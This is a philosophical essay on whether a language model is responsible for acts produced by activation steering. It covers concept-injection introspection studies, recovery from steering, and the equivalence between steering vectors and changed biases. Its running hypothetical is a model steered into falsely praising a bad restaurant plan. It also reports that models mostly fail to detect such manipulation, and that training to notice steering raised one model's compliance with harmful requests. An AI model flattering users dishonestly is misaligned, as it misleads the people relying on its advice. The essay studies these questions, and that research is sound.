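Professor Plum doesn't know about the button. In the 2014 version of Case 1, the egoism it produces is familiar to him, so nothing in his own mind gives him reason for suspicion. We might judge him differently if he had noticed. Suppose a doctor warns a man that his new tablets can cause sudden rages. We expect him to recognise a rage when it starts and leave the room. If he stays and hits somebody, the tablets excuse him less than they would a man who didn't know what was happening to him.

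A steered model might be in either man's position. If it can tell that something is pushing it to praise a bad restaurant plan, and it can hold back, it may be answerable for not holding back. If it can't notice the push or can't resist it, we can't blame it for failing to resist. The model's attitude to the praise afterwards also matters. Some philosophers think that a person who accepts an act as her own is responsible for it, however the act came about.

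### Injected thoughts

We learn little by asking a steered model whether it feels steered. Models train on human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can produce convincing reports that have nothing to do with their activations. Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known concept into a model's activations and checking whether its reports matched, a method he calls concept injection. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested the company's own Claude models.

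He made the vector for "bread" by the usual subtraction, comparing the prompt "Tell me about bread" with prompts that replaced "bread" with many other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer, and on others he added nothing.

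A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word for that concept. The last requirement matters because a model steered towards bread will soon start writing about bread. It could then work out from its own text that somebody had steered it, as an outside reader could.

Lindsey tried 50 concepts. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models raised no false alarms. He also injected the vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often.

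In most trials, the model failed to report the injection. Weak injections usually went unnoticed. Others influenced the model's answer even as it denied them, as when a model with the vector for "ocean" replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the response, and a model with the "vegetables" vector ignored the question and said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. A model can therefore report steering only when the injection is strong enough to notice but weak enough that the model can still answer the question.

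Noticing the steering was also easier in these trials than in Plum's situation, because Lindsey told the models that injections were possible. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept. Bread also stands out more in a conversation about injected thoughts than a push towards flattery does in a review of somebody's plan, where some praise is normal.

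### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

A vector might make a model say "yes" without the model detecting anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a yes-or-no test in which the injections shifted the answers to all yes-or-no questions alike, and this shift accounted for all of the apparent detection. Claude's answers to Lindsey's unrelated questions are evidence against this explanation for Claude, but outsiders can't repeat his experiment without access to the model's activations. Later researchers have mostly used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

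Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a much larger version of the experiment on two of the biggest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, up to 54 per cent of Qwen's usable answers and up to 32 per cent of Llama's reported an injection. There were no false alarms in the few dozen trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" in three cases out of four.

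Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something has happened but not what it is. They attribute correct answers to the steering itself, since steering a model towards bread makes it likely to say "bread" in any conversation. Two further results support this. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections were at later layers. Wrong guesses also came after about 12 words, while right ones often came much later, perhaps because the steering needed time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

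Even detection depends partly on how the researchers ask. At one setting, Qwen said it felt that it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and it agreed in 16 per cent of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than that, so a bias towards saying yes doesn't explain everything. But Lederman and Mahowald have lost confidence in their earlier view that the models have direct access to their own states, because the results changed so much with the length and wording of the prompt.

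Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models detect only that their state is unusual, not that somebody has intervened in it. A test that contains only normal trials and injected ones can't distinguish these possibilities. They added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two.

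This distinction is crucial for working out whether models can inspect their own states, but it matters less for responsibility. The man on the new tablets doesn't need to know whether the tablets or a bad night's sleep made him furious, because being furious is reason enough to leave the room. A general alarm could likewise give a model a reason to check its answer. But a model that doesn't know which way it is being pushed won't know what to check for, and a push towards something it often does anyway may not set off the alarm.

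Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism that detects injected steering vectors in Gemma3-27B. They found a group of features, called gates, that make the model deny an injection by default. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to many different vectors and switch the gates off. Some pairs of exactly opposite vectors both triggered detection, which shouldn't happen if injections merely pushed the model along a single line towards "yes".

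This ability seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Macar and colleagues tested snapshots of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, from successive stages of its training, and it could not tell injected trials from normal ones until after preference training. But training can also hide the ability. When they removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having any thoughts to report.

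*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and what location it reports. The experiment used only the first token of the model's answer, so the model could not have inferred from its own words that something was wrong.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may be asked about steering only after the steering has stopped. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether somebody had injected a concept. To detect the steering, the model could use only its stored states for the earlier tokens. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word, rather than collecting written answers.

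When they asked only the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The signal was often strong in layers near the end of the network, but the last two or three layers weakened it before it could affect the answer.

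Explaining the mechanism doesn't always help. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked about as well as the correct explanation, and sometimes better. What a model can report about past steering therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and the best prompt differs between models.

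*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a similar gap in eight smaller open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. In more than 78,000 measurements, none of them did better than chance at reporting whether Ferrara had altered its computation. Yet a simple classifier that read the activations of two of these models was correct in 96 per cent of cases for one and 75 per cent for the other. One model gave the same answer on every trial, but expressed less confidence in it when Ferrara had intervened.

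It would be a stretch to say that these models noticed the intervention. A man with high blood pressure may feel nothing, and we don't blame him for ignoring it before a doctor measures it. Similarly, a model can't use information in its activations to correct itself unless that information can affect what it says or does.

Models can be trained to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on concepts that were not in the training set. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 8 per cent, with no false alarms, and named the right concept 71 per cent of the time. But when the researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors made by other methods, it detected those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones in its training and missed nearly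 all the others.

The trained models were also easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of the models factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer, and all five were more susceptible after the training. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, gave the wrong answer 21 per cent of the time before the training and 35 per cent after it, averaged over several steering strengths. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards.

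The training may have weakened the models in ways that have nothing to do with noticing steering. After it, Qwen complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 per cent. So we can't conclude that noticing steering makes a model less able to resist it. But learning to report steering didn't protect these models from it, which suggests that a model may notice steering without being able to do much about it.

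### Getting back to the question

Models sometimes recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do 38 ordinary things, such as organising a closet, while steering them towards unrelated topics at every token. For each topic, they set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and looked for phrases such as "wait, that's not right" to identify where a model had restarted its answer.

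In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards positions of the human body. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, but the steering vector was still on and still having some effect, as the new explanation included an irrelevant law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered trials and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved theirs in fewer than 1 per cent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so restarting is not just a habit of theirs. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7 per cent of trials and improved its answer in 14.8 per cent. The instruction made it restart more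 often, but about half of its restarts improved the answer both with and without it.

A model that restarts its answer may have detected the steering, or it may only have noticed that what it just wrote was off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers that had included a restart and had the same model continue them without steering, as its own answers. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 per cent of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. The text alone can therefore prompt a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

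This does not explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector still pushes it off topic. The new, relevant text may keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the steered model a relevant passage of the same length as the text that had followed a restart, then scoring what it wrote next. Its continuations scored 30.4 on average, compared with 8.7 without the passage. But the text that models had written after restarting scored 54.5, so relevant text seems to explain only about half of the improvement.

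The rest could be due to internal resistance, or the model's own correction might help it more than another relevant passage would. The comparison may also be biased. McKenzie and colleagues chose these 447 episodes because the model had recovered in them, which could make the text after the restarts look better than a typical continuation.

These restarts show that a steered model can occasionally use its own words as the kind of feedback that Bishop's test for control requires. But the steering in these trials pushed the model off topic, and a passage about lying down obviously doesn't answer a question about probability. Plum's button produces false praise for a restaurant plan, which is on topic and reads like a normal review, so the model has less reason to stop when it reads what it has written. McKenzie and colleagues have not yet tested steering towards dishonest or harmful answers.

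It is also hard to say how much resistance we could fairly expect. Mele's Carl gives in to his urges to snack only about one time in twenty, so it is natural to think he could have resisted those times too. Llama, by contrast, recovers from steering only about one time in twenty-six. It may be able to recover from most steering but rarely do so, or it may be able to recover only with certain combinations of vector and question. Recoveries were most common in a narrow range of steering strengths, and at higher strengths the text broke down into repetition, which suggests that in many trials the model had no real chance of recovering.

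Running each trial many times with different random choices would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model sometimes recovered in almost every trial, it would be more plausible that it could have recovered in the runs where it failed. If it recovered only in a few easy trials, those recoveries would not be evidence about whether it could have recovered in the others.

The instruction to watch for going off topic is like the doctor's warning about the tablets. A model that receives such a warning and can act on it has less of an excuse than one that doesn't. But an engineer who steers a model doesn't have to warn it, and she can also interfere with its ability to recover. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing randomly chosen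 features did not reduce it. If an engineer disables whatever a model would use to notice or correct her steering, the model is not at fault for failing to do so.

### The word "bread"

A model that neither notices nor resists steering may still accept the result as its own. Lindsey tested whether a Claude model would accept a word it had not chosen. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, the model usually said it was an accident.

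He repeated the exchange but injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, which came before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. Sometimes it said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case the reason was so far-fetched that the model backed away from it. (Lindsey didn't count answers like that as disowning the word, so his figures may slightly overstate the effect.)

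Neither injecting the vector for another word nor injecting "bread" after the reply reduced the denials as much. The model's answer therefore seems to have depended on whether its earlier activations contained the word. People do something similar when they decide whether a remark was a slip of the tongue by remembering what they were about to say.

This method is sensible and normally gives the right answer. It failed in this experiment because Lindsey had written the word. The injection planted evidence that the model had intended to write it, so the model's claim of ownership fitted the evidence but was false.

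Other research suggests that models do have something like a plan to check against. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models largely settle on the topic of an open-ended answer before they write its first token. If somebody else starts the answer on a different topic, the model becomes less certain about what comes next. But when a model is asked whether a passage is its own, it uses a different mechanism, which operates only just before it answers. Its answer may therefore not reflect a sense of authorship that it had all along.

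*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost every model tested was close to chance at recognising text that somebody else had put into its answers, unless the prompt mentioned this possibility. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed above chance with every wording of the prompt, and it did so on two of the three collections of transcripts.

If a model seldom disowns words that someone else wrote for it, we should expect it to disown steered words even less often. It wrote the false praise for the restaurant plan itself, after the steering had shifted its activations towards praise. When the model checks whether the praise matches what it was going to say, it will probably find that it does.

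### Reports from people under brain stimulation

Brain stimulation can mislead people about their own actions in similar ways. The neurophysiologist José Delgado described one case in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). When he stimulated a region deep in a patient's brain, the patient turned and moved slowly to one side, as if looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient took the movements to be spontaneous and always had an explanation, such as looking for slippers, having heard a noise or feeling restless.

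Delgado couldn't tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then tried to explain, or something like a hallucination that made the patient look around. The patient would give the same reason either way. In the first case the patient would have made it up after moving, while in the second it would be the real reason for the movement, even though the current produced it.

Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a limb or to speak. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, made patients move, but they firmly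 denied having moved.

Another of Delgado's patients noticed the manipulation. He tried to keep his hand open, but the current closed it, and he remarked that the doctor's electricity was stronger than his will. Nobody would blame him for what the hand did. The patient with the slippers claimed the movements as voluntary, but that claim alone is a poor reason to treat the two patients differently.

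### What a claim of ownership proves

For Frankfurt, an act is a person's own if the person identifies with its motive. The addict who hates his craving doesn't meet this condition when he takes the drug. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, whose craving is just as strong but who is glad to have it and would want it back if it faded. He held that the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug, even though he couldn't have stopped himself. He also thought it doesn't matter how a person comes to identify with a desire, so Plum can meet Frankfurt's condition in Case 1.

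On this view, the bread experiment does not show that a model could become responsible for a steered act by accepting it, because saying that you meant to do something is different from identifying with your motive. The unwilling addict means to take the drug but does not identify with his desire for it. To find out whether a model identifies with the motive behind its flattery, we would have to ask whether it wants a wish to please the user to determine what it says about her plan, not just whether the praise was an accident.

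An engineer could steer the answer to that question too. Suppose she adds one vector that makes the model eager to please and another that makes it approve of that eagerness. The model praises the bad plan, and when the user asks about its motives, it defends flattery as a form of kindness. As far as anyone can tell, it meets Frankfurt's condition. A hard-liner may say that the praise is therefore the model's own. But the second vector seems to have increased the engineer's control over the model without increasing the model's control over itself.

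Frankfurt could reply that real identification takes more than one approving remark. In his later work, he required a person to be wholehearted about a desire, meaning she is satisfied with it and has no wish to change it. A steering vector might not make a model wholehearted. The model might defend flattery in this review and condemn it a moment later, when the user asks what makes a good friend. Researchers would get better evidence by looking for such conflicts than by relying on a single claim of ownership. But if the steering removed all of them, the same difficulty would return.

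The engineer would learn more by switching the steering off before asking. She could show the model the plan and the praise in a fresh run, so that no stored states from the steered run remained, and explain what she had done. She should ask whether the model still thinks the plan is excellent rather than whether it wrote the praise, since models tend to accept text that appears under their name as their own. We more readily excuse people who say something cruel when drunk if they take it back when sober.

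If the unsteered model took the praise back, we would have a reason to think the steering had made it say something it didn't accept. If it defended the praise even after the engineer pointed out the missing rent, that would be some evidence that the steering had brought out a tendency it already had. But defending the praise would also be a new, unsteered act. Suppose Plum learned about the button and said he was glad White was dead. We could blame him for being glad without first deciding whether he was responsible for killing her.

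## Is constant steering any different from a permanently changed model?

A steering vector that pushes a model towards flattery looks like an outside influence, because an engineer switched it on and can switch it off. But suppose she never switches it off, so the program adds the same vector, at the same strength, to every token of every conversation. After a year, we may be tempted to say that the model is a flatterer, and we don't usually excuse flatterers just because something made them that way.

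### Moving the vector into the model

The last step inside a layer usually multiplies a list of numbers, z, by a table of weights, W, and may then add a fixed list called the bias, b. Training sets both W and b. If the engineer adds a steering vector straight after this step, the result is:

(Wz + b) + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

The left side describes the original layer with steering, and the right side a layer with a different bias and no steering. Since α and v never change, the engineer can calculate b + αv once, save it in place of b and delete the steering code. Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the two models give every possible next token the same score after any prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences.

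In the earlier two-number model of formality and weddings, suppose the layer's bias is (1, 0.5) and Wz for the tax question is (2, 0.5), so the activation is (3, 1). Steering at a strength of 4 makes it (3, 5). If the engineer instead changes the bias to (1, 4.5), the layer produces (3, 5) without steering. For the cake question, both methods give (3, 10).

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also rewrite steering as a change of bias, and use this to compare it with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning can change W as well as b, so its effect on an activation, unlike a steering vector's, depends on the input. But the two behaved similarly when Xu and colleagues scaled them up and down. The log-odds of the target concept first rose almost linearly and then levelled off, while the models became less able to produce coherent, relevant answers.

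An engineer can store a constant offset in the bias. Changing W alone cannot supply one, because Wz is zero when z is all zeros, whatever W contains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the derivation by stating that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but the paper stores steering by changing only W, and the statement is correct for that case. Some models, including Llama, have no bias at this step, which amounts to a bias of zero, so the engineer would have to add one to the model's design.

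### Where the equivalence stops

Steering is equivalent to a fixed change in the model's bias only if the program adds the same vector at every token, including the tokens of the prompt. If the engineer steers only the answers, or only some conversations, no fixed bias will reproduce the effect, because a bias applies to every token in every conversation.

Changing the bias can't reproduce a clamp either, because a clamp pushes some activations further than others, while a bias adds the same amount to all of them.

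Steering that doesn't use a constant vector can also be made permanent. Removing a direction changes different activations by different amounts, yet Glass and colleagues describe how to build the removal into a model by deleting that direction from every table of weights that writes to the activations. An engineer could make a clamp on a sparse-autoencoder feature permanent by adding the relevant part of the autoencoder to the model. We therefore learn little about what an edit does to the model's reasoning by knowing whether it is live or built in.

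The bias's location also matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with a bias deeper inside a layer. Training adjusts the two differently because a further calculation in the layer changes the deeper bias's effect before it reaches the rest of the model.

The equivalence also holds in only one direction, because any constant vector can be written as a change of bias, but most fine-tuning can't be written as a constant vector. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert fine-tuning into steering vectors by averaging its effect over many prompts. The result is an approximation, and their upper bound on part of the error grows with the square of the steering strength. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find that small changes to weights and activations have closely related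 effects, but that each method can do things the other can't.

### Steering vectors that come from training

Researchers already train constant vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one adjustable vector at the end of every layer, froze all the original weights, and rewarded the models for solving maths problems. On a set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66 to 87 per cent, the same gain as from training all its weights. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 29 to 80 per cent with the vectors alone and to 86 per cent with full training.

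Some of the improvement may have come from learning to put the answer in a box, since the reward counted only boxed answers. Sinii and colleagues also suspect that adding the same vector to every token limited what the method could achieve. Even so, most people would say that these models had learned to do maths better, not that somebody was manipulating them whenever they solved a problem.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also have nearly the same effect as adding a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including one that trained it to prefer risky choices. They examined what the fine-tuning added to the activations for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along one line.

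This doesn't show that the fine-tuning added a constant vector, because the comparison ignored how large the additions were and which way they pointed along the line. Wang and colleagues also extracted a fixed vector from a model fine-tuned on a different task, about an unnamed mathematical function, and that vector reproduced the effect less reliably than the fine-tuning did. But the risk result suggests that training a model to like risk and steering it towards risk can be much the same change.

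A constant vector can still have very different effects on different prompts. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied six image generators that other researchers had improved by reward-based training. They added vectors to the versions from before this training and recovered 90 to 96 per cent of the improvement. The vectors varied with the stage of drawing but not with the prompt, so they contained no information about which words or objects a user wanted in the picture, and the generator had to supply it. Likewise, a flattery vector contains no information about restaurants, so a model that praises a particular menu has to work out what is on it.

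### From a live vector to an original bias

These results let us adapt Pereboom's four-case argument to models. In the first case, an engineer steers a model towards flattery in every conversation. In the second, her colleague adds the same vector to the bias of another copy. In the third, a rival company trains the same original model on users' ratings and, because users like praise, ends up with the same bias. In the fourth, a model has had this bias since its first training, so a less flattering version never existed. All four models have the same W and the same total bias, and all of them falsely praise six in ten bad restaurant plans.

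In Pereboom's argument, readers have to judge whether programming Plum at the start of his life differs in any relevant way from pressing a button just before he reasons. With the constantly steered model and the permanently changed one, we know that the calculations are the same. In *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, Cohen similarly takes Plum's reasoning in the 2014 version of the story to be intrinsically the same in all four cases, with only its outside causes differing. Anyone who excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 4 therefore seems to need a condition on responsibility that concerns something outside his reasoning.

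Cohen points out that this condition need not be about the past. If a cause can happen at the same time as its effect, the neuroscientists could influence Plum at the moment he decides. A soft-liner could then excuse the steered model because something outside it is acting on it now, and hold the model with the edited bias responsible because nothing outside it is. This distinction depends on what "outside" and "now" mean when the two models' calculations are identical.

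### What is left of the difference

Somebody can still change or stop constant steering, but anybody who can edit the weights can also subtract αv from the bias, so steering and a permanent change differ only in how convenient they are to undo. Suppose the engineer loses the password to the steering settings, and nobody can alter the vector any more. It would be strange if this made the model's next piece of false praise more blameworthy.

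The engineer's control over the vector does affect her own responsibility. If she learns that the model is misleading restaurant owners and could stop it in a minute, she has less excuse for doing nothing than if she had sold the model years ago and could no longer reach it. But we can blame her more without blaming the model less.

Another suggestion is that the vector sits in a separate file and so isn't part of the model. This sounds important in light of a distinction Cohen describes. The compatibilist Kadri Vihvelin separates having what it takes to do something from also having the opportunity. When the cellist Jacqueline du Pré was on an aeroplane without a cello, she still had what it takes to play one. If the vector is outside the model, we might say the model has what it takes to review the plan honestly, but the vector interferes. If the vector is part of the bias, we might say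 the model itself is worse at honest reviewing.

However, an engineer can turn a constantly steered model into a permanently changed one by copying some numbers between files. Companies often store the results of fine-tuning separately from the original weights and combine them only when the model runs, but we still treat the combination as a single model. To learn what a model is capable of, we should probably look at the whole system that produces its answers.

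The most promising candidate for a difference is that a steered model has an unsteered version to compare it with, but permanently changed models can have one too. Comparing the two versions can show that the steered model would have mentioned the missing rent without the vector. We can make the same comparison for the model with the edited bias and the one trained on users' ratings, since both have unflattering versions. We can even create an unflattering version of the model that always had the bias by subtracting αv from that bias. We can't tell from the algebra which version is the real one, because we could equally describe the honest model as the flattering model steered by −αv.

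The honest version is special only because it existed first and somebody changed it. That history distinguishes the first three models from the one that always had the bias, but it doesn't separate live steering from an edited bias.

Making a change permanent doesn't necessarily make the changed agent responsible either. De Marco and Cyr describe Mele's example of Sweet Sally, in which psychologists replace Sally's values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and worked to become that way. They then leave her alone, and she kills her neighbour the next day. Many people think she isn't responsible for the killing, although nobody is controlling her by then.

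McKenna suggests that someone like Sally is as responsible as Chuck for killing, but that only Chuck is also responsible for having become a killer. This difference would not exist between an original model and an altered one, since no model chose its first training either.

### The devil and the neurologist

In his 1975 paper *Three Concepts of Free Action*, Frankfurt imagined a devil or neurologist who can control somebody's mind and body, either continuously or by making a lasting change. Under continuous control, the manipulator produces each of the subject's mental and physical states by a separate intervention. Frankfurt thought that such a subject is not a person at all, because his states are connected to one another only through the manipulator.

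Alternatively, the manipulator might give the subject a stable character, or programme, and then change it rarely or never. The subject's later thoughts and actions would come from this programme as he responds to what happens around him. Frankfurt saw no reason why this subject couldn't become morally responsible the way other people do, by identifying with some of his desires and making them his own.

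A constant steering vector resembles both a manipulator's control of a marionette and Frankfurt's stable programme, but it is much closer to the programme because it does exactly what a bias would do. The software adds the vector at every token, as the manipulator acts on the marionette at every moment. But marionette control requires the manipulator to pick each state, not just to exert constant influence. Under constant steering, nobody chooses a new push for each of the model's states, and those states still influence one another.

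On Frankfurt's view, a model under constant steering could be responsible for its false praise if it identified with the motive for giving it. If an engineer instead adjusted the vector before every answer to get the reply she wanted, the model would be more like a marionette.

This verdict fits the rest of Frankfurt's theory. As Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, free will on Frankfurt's account depends only on an agent's psychological structure at the time of action. Sally is a difficult case for this account because her new values fit together as well as Chuck's do, so Frankfurt has to accept that she may be responsible for killing someone on the first morning she has them.

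### Whether a time lag helps

Pereboom would say that Frankfurt's stable programme only moves the manipulation to an earlier date. He thinks it makes no difference whether the neuroscientists program Plum two seconds or thirty years before the murder. De Marco and Cyr describe another of Mele's examples, in which a goddess called Diana knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its exact state. She creates a fertilised egg because she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular action thirty years later. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for the action, even though Diana never interferes with him again.

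The passing of time can't itself make an agent responsible, so defenders of Frankfurt's distinction need to point to something that happens in the meantime, and for people a lot does. A man whose upbringing made him selfish has years in which friends complain, he loses things he values because of his selfishness, and he can try to become kinder. Ernie still has these opportunities despite Diana's foresight, which is one reason to treat him differently from a man who became selfish a moment ago.

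Models ordinarily have no such interval to reconsider. Their weights stay the same between conversations, so a model that has run for a year with a bias that makes it flatter users starts its latest conversation from the same place as its first. If time weakens an excuse because it lets an agent reconsider, it doesn't weaken the excuse for either the steered model or the one with the edited bias, unless the model has a lasting memory or somebody trains it further.

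Further training can produce something like growing out of a trait. Glass and colleagues changed the weights of five models to strengthen a direction for brevity, which shortened their average answers from 108 tokens to 61. They then trained the models on ordinary instruction-following examples. Llama-3.2-3B stayed as brief as before, but SOLAR-10.7B went back from 72 tokens to 128, about its original length. Yet across all their experiments, including those on another behaviour, the training reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit to the weights, so where a trait faded, changes elsewhere in the model must have offset the edit.

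A person can similarly learn to manage a permanent bad temper. But we give people credit for this partly because the effort is their own, whereas the researchers chose SOLAR's training examples.

### People whose stimulation never stops

Deep brain stimulation is the closest human counterpart to a constant steering vector. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a small generator under the skin, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. In many patients the device runs day and night on settings that change only when a doctor adjusts them. (Newer adaptive devices vary the stimulation with the patient's brain activity, which makes them more like a clamp.)

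In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man treated with deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease. With the stimulation on, he could move well, but he became manic and ran up serious debts. When doctors turned it down, his judgement returned but he was confined to bed, and they found no setting that avoided both problems. They asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he was competent to decide. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

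Writers disagree about what such patients are responsible for. In 2013, Pim Haselager and Laura Klaming asked whether the law should hold patients responsible for harm that results from personality changes under stimulation, and left much of the question open. In 2016, Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman argued that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have his motives, and that brain stimulation can therefore diminish it. A follower of Frankfurt would ask only whether the patient identifies with his motives now. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues have warned that the debate relies on rather little evidence that stimulation changes personality.

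The Dutch patient also agreed to the stimulation knowing what it did to him. That might make him indirectly responsible for some of its results, as a drunk driver is for a crash, although he agreed to live where other people could limit the damage. A model isn't indirectly responsible in this way if nobody asked it before turning the steering on.

But it isn't clear that the electrodes themselves excuse the Dutch patient's debts. Mania impairs judgement whatever causes it, and we would make similar allowances for a man whose mania had nothing to do with a device. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported a more harmless change in a man receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash, and went back to his old favourites whenever the generator ran down. If he had stolen a Johnny Cash record, the stimulation would have been a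 poor excuse, because it changed his taste in music but left him able to see why he should pay.

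## Does partial or occasional steering leave the model some responsibility?

Most steering is less complete than a flattery vector that is always on. An engineer can limit the steering in several ways, and each leaves something different to the model. She can add the vector at a low strength, so that the model still criticises many bad restaurant plans. She can edit only one layer or clamp only one feature. She can edit the activations at a single token, such as the last one in the prompt, or steer only one conversation in a thousand. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, she can steer the reasoning but not the answer.

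An intervention can be small in one respect and total in another. In the 2001 version of Case 1, which Matheson calls "sporadic continuous manipulation", the manipulation is occasional but total while it lasts. Being free of it on other days gives Plum no control on the day of the murder. If a model is responsible for an act performed under occasional steering, the most likely reason is that the steering left something intact during that act.

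### Conditional steering and capping

Engineers often want steering to act only when it is needed. A vector for refusal, for instance, makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) solves this by adding a condition. The program measures the cosine similarity between the model's activation at one layer and a second vector, which represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful request. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If it passes a threshold, the program adds the refusal vector throughout the answer. The program checks the condition only once, when the model processes the prompt, so nothing the model writes later can switch the steering off.

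A condition can also determine the direction of steering. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer questions about pictures. If a user asks what "the man" is holding in a picture of several men, such models tend to pick one man and answer. The researchers wanted the models to ask which man the user meant, or to describe each of them, but only when the question was unclear. They trained a classifier to recognise unclear questions, then steered towards this behaviour when a question was unclear and away from it otherwise. The models handled 59 per cent of questions appropriately on average with a suitable prompt and steering in one direction only, and 77 per cent when the classifier chose the direction.

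The classifier read the activations of only one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the classifier's output determined how the program steered all three. The other two models' own states had no effect on which way they were steered.

Activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces, acts only when an activation falls below a set level. It uses a direction, v, that runs from the other characters a model can play towards its default character, a helpful assistant:

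h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

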